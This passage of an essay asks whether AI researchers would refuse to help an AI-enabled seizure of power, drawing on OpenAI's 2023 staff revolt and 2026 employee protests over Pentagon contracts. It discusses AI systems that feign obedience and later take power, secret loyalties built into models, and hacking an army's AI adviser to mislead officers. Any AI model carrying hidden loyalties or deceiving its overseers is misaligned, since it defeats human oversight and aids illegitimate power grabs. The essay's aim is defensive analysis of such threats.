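The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills a coup needs. The systems of 2025 had not reached that level. The open or secret loyalties of AI systems matter most once armies or governments depend on them. The three authors do not assume that one company is far ahead, though they think that would greatly increase the risk. They also do not assume that AI systems really are obedient. A system that only pretended to obey might help with a coup and later take power itself.

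One objection is that a coup still needs human soldiers to occupy the capital, because armies have not replaced their infantry with robots. The paper's reply is that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. In one of its scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that advises an army's officers, and it tells all of them at once that the coup has already won. This would work like the radio broadcast Singh describes, but more persuasively, and it would work on human soldiers.

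Secret loyalties are a more doubtful threat. The paper concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to build one into a prominent AI system unnoticed, and that detection methods may improve too. Much depends on whether auditors have AI as good as that of the company they are checking. The paper calls the risk "alarmingly high" but gives no probability and supports the claim mainly with scenarios.

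Even if they are right, people would still have to build the first obedient system, remove its safeguards or give the chief executive unmonitored access. A seizure of power would need the cooperation of these insiders, which would put them in much the same position as Alpha's officers in Moscow. AI researchers have never received such an order, but they have clashed with their employers over other issues.

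### OpenAI's staff in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board, which ran the non-profit that controlled the company, had the legal power to dismiss him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

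The staff had several reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, and many employees admired Altman. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and his departure put that deal at risk. Microsoft had offered to hire anyone who left, so they risked little by signing. They could also see more and more of their colleagues signing.

Staff at a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, can therefore organise over a weekend and win. But in this case they used that power to support a leader against the board that was supposed to check him. They may have been right about the board, and nobody was trying to seize a state. Still, a chief executive planning something illegal could hope for the same loyalty, and his employees' shares would give them the same reason to keep him.

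### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let the armed forces use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

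Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and there were nearly 900 by 10 March. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that only about half of the first 450 signatories gave their names. The letter addressed a coordination game in which each company might give in because it expected the others to.

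OpenAI signed its own contract within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Altman had told his staff that the contract would contain the same safety limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. He later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned.

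Google signed its contract with the Pentagon in late April, a day after about 600 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents, according to *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations*. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a lawyer who assessed the terms says Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use.

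Google told its staff it was proud to work with the military. It could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed how a company might suffer for refusing. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, gives employees channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Its internal review has had some effect, as Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an ethics review, according to The Next Web.

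Protest had worked better in 2018, when thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff. In 2026 many employees did not know that Google was negotiating.

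### One researcher's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he explains that he did not try to organise a walkout, because he thought Google would barely notice if a hundred ordinary engineers left, but that a few stars were very hard to replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018.

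Turner collected about 250 signatures asking Dean to act, and several senior colleagues signalled that they would back him. But Turner designed the plan to depend only on Dean. He reasoned that if it depended on several people, Google could offer each of them a $15 million retention bonus. Once a few accepted, the others would not know who was still committed, and they would stay too.

Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a New York Times report that these signatures made some officials warier of relying on Google. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who, as far as Turner knows, never evaluated it. Turner learned from a group chat at 11.45 at night that Google had signed the contract. He resigned in June. Dean left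 in August and has not publicly linked his departure to the contract.

Because the contract contained no binding limits, Turner assumes that Dean never threatened to leave. He is guessing, and he will not say what they discussed when they met. Dean may have argued in private and lost. Hassabis might answer that staying gives him influence over later decisions, as many Italian professors and French judges argued when they swore their oaths.

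Staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise their unions and wanted a right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Engadget, *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*). Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise" (Outlook Business, *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership*). In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned. Liguori had concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike (HR NEWS, *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*).

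None of this tested whether researchers would help overthrow a constitution, because an elected government wanted to buy a product for lawful purposes. A military officer who refused an order because he disliked a lawful policy would be defying civilian control. Altman made a similar point in March when he said it was "bad for society" if companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The employees who stayed in their jobs might well refuse to help with a self-coup.

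Turner began his campaign out of anger at killings by federal immigration officers, and Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the Pentagon. They were entitled to act on these views. But if managers and the public see researchers as opponents of one party, they may dismiss a warning about a real seizure of power as partisan. Researchers would be easier to believe if they kept a refusal to help overthrow a constitution separate from their objections to policy.

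### Soldiers and researchers

| | Soldiers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Armies teach them whom they serve, with uneven results | Employers rarely teach anything about seizures of power |
| Legal duty | Many must refuse manifestly unlawful orders | Ordinary criminal law and an employment contract |
| Clear forbidden act | Entering parliament to stop a vote | Few, since sabotage can look like routine engineering |
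| Discipline | Prison for disobedience, and sometimes for obedience | Dismissal |
| Shared identity | One service with common traditions | Rival companies, though people move between them |
| Pay and shares | Salary, pension and promotion | Often shares that lose value if the company suffers |
| Secrecy | Others can see troops and tanks | The work can stay inside a data centre |
| Leaving | Restricted, especially in a crisis | Usually possible at once |
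| Replacement | Another unit or commander | Hard for a few stars, easier for most |

The researchers' greatest disadvantage is probably the lack of a clearly forbidden act to refuse. Breaking into a parliament is clearly forbidden, but engineers routinely add examples to a model's training data or give a manager's account wider access. In classified work, the government can also decide which employees learn the purpose, so a plotter could tell only the few most likely to help.

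Researchers have advantages too. Unlike soldiers, they can usually discuss a refusal, sign letters and form unions without breaking the law. They are used to arguing with their managers. They may also have weeks to think about a suspicious project and consult a lawyer, whereas Colonel Cho in Seoul had only minutes.

The best-known researchers also risk far less by refusing than a colonel who faces a court-martial, because every competitor wants to hire them. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that licensed the technology of the start-up Character.ai and brought back its founders, including Noam Shazeer. By June 2026 Shazeer was leaving again, according to Fortune (2026). Less famous employees have more to lose. Some current and former DeepMind staff told the BBC they feared that speaking publicly about military work could harm their careers. Until 2024, people who left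 OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that condition after journalists revealed it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Because leaving is easy, researchers may also resign instead of resisting. A researcher who resigns leaves the project to colleagues who are willing to continue, as General Beck did in 1938, and can no longer see what the company does next. An employee who stays, refuses a particular task and reports it will often do more to stop a seizure of power.

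### How many people would a plot need?

AI companies' figures suggest that the companies are starting to need people less. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate.

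OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Companies like OpenAI benefit from impressive figures, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how many people would notice a secret change, since an engineer who writes no code may still read all of it.

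A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each person a plotter must recruit has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing him. With twenty recruits, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of exposure is 64 per cent. The last column shows the effect of a norm that raises each person's chance of exposing him to 20 per cent.

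| People the plot needs | Exposure at 5% each | Exposure at 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |

In this example, a norm against helping with a seizure of power makes the most difference when the plotter needs about ten people. If he needs a hundred, somebody will probably expose the plot even if the norm is weak, and if he needs nobody, even the strongest norm is useless. A real plotter would try to choose people who will keep quiet, which lowers the chance of exposure, although he may misjudge one of them. If companies go on automating their research, the norm could become more valuable for a few years and then lose its effect.

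Companies could postpone that loss by letting employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, as Forethought recommends. Separate human teams would control different stages of the work, and several people would review all the code. These checks would slow a company down, so a chief executive could remove them in the name of efficiency without arousing much suspicion. Dividing the work can also make a plot harder to recognise, as it did for some officers in South Korea.

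### Law, lists and promises

Whistleblower laws help most when the company is breaking the law and the government is not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. But the act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a short list of causes. A hidden loyalty in a government's AI system might cause no such harm until it was too late. California's general labour law does protect employees who report other suspected crimes to a public agency.

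In a self-coup, the agency that receives an employee's report may answer to the leader planning the coup. An employee who instead told a journalist about classified work could go to prison. Legislators from more than one party would need a secure way to receive such reports. Forethought also wants companies to share information about their most powerful systems with legislators from all the major parties, so that an employee would not have to explain everything from the beginning.

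A written list of forbidden acts could give researchers something closer to the soldier's rule about parliament. Drawing on the rules that Forethought suggests for AI systems, employees could agree never to

- train a system to serve one person's interests secretly;
- give anyone, including the chief executive, unmonitored access to a model without safeguards;
- hide a system's abilities from the people who are supposed to check it;
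- help a leader make a government's AI put his orders above the law.

An engineer could apply most of this list without deciding whether a president was behaving constitutionally. The list would need careful exceptions, because safety researchers deliberately train deceptive models so they can learn to detect them, and often test models without safeguards. It could allow such work if a second team approves it and keeps a record. An engineer whose manager asked him to leave no record would then know that something was wrong.

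Google has a poor record on public promises. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Google also promised that year not to build AI for weapons, but removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. Turner thinks that signatories who stayed after the Pentagon deal broke the pledge. They could reply that selling a general-purpose model is different from supporting a weapon. The pledge did not settle this, because it did not specify any event that would oblige them to act.

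A better promise would specify what would trigger it and what employees would then do. For example, employees could promise to stop work if the company trained a secret loyalty into a model and at least fifty colleagues stopped too, so that nobody would have to act alone. But if the names were public, a chief executive would know whom to buy off, dismiss or exclude from the project. An independent lawyer or union could hold the names and reveal them only once enough people had signed.

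### AI systems trained to refuse

If AI systems do the work that people once did, they might also refuse to help seize power. Anthropic tries to achieve this through its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave and which the company uses to train it. The constitution points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request.

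One of the few absolute rules in Claude's constitution forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power openly and by a fair process, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account.

Under Claude's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that the people in charge of it are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping them, but it should not deceive them, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. This is much like an army that refuses to clear a parliament for a president but does not act as a guardian and remove him. An AI system that intervened whenever it thought a country's constitution was in danger would itself threaten elected governments, particularly if plotters could persuade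 it that the danger was real.

AI systems would have some advantages over soldiers. Claude has no pension or family for a ruler to threaten. If training has worked, every copy will refuse, so no copy has to guess what the others will do. But this uniformity is also a weakness, because an argument that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive them all, whereas a ruler has to win over colonels one at a time.

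An AI system may also fail to recognise what it is helping with. A plotter can divide a plan into small requests, some of which will look like ordinary lobbying or a routine search for software faults. Forethought notes that the pattern may appear only across many conversations, so it wants companies to keep records and review them afterwards. In a legal dispute between president and legislature, a model would have the same difficulty as an officer in judging which side was acting lawfully.

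The larger problem is who controls the training. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can rewrite it, as Germany's generals rewrote their soldiers' oath in 1934. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models, and the company says it also has specialised models that do not fully fit it. Customers have influence too. Google has agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The Intercept, which later interviewed Liguori (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), reported in September that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "Designed to Rarely Say No".

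Some technical measures would make it harder to change a model secretly. Developers can compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone with access can check whether somebody has altered the model. They can require several people to approve each change, and let outside auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model. A chief executive who wanted to train the refusal out of a model would then need the help or silence of the people who run these checks. There might be only a dozen of them, but they could recognise such an order as forbidden.
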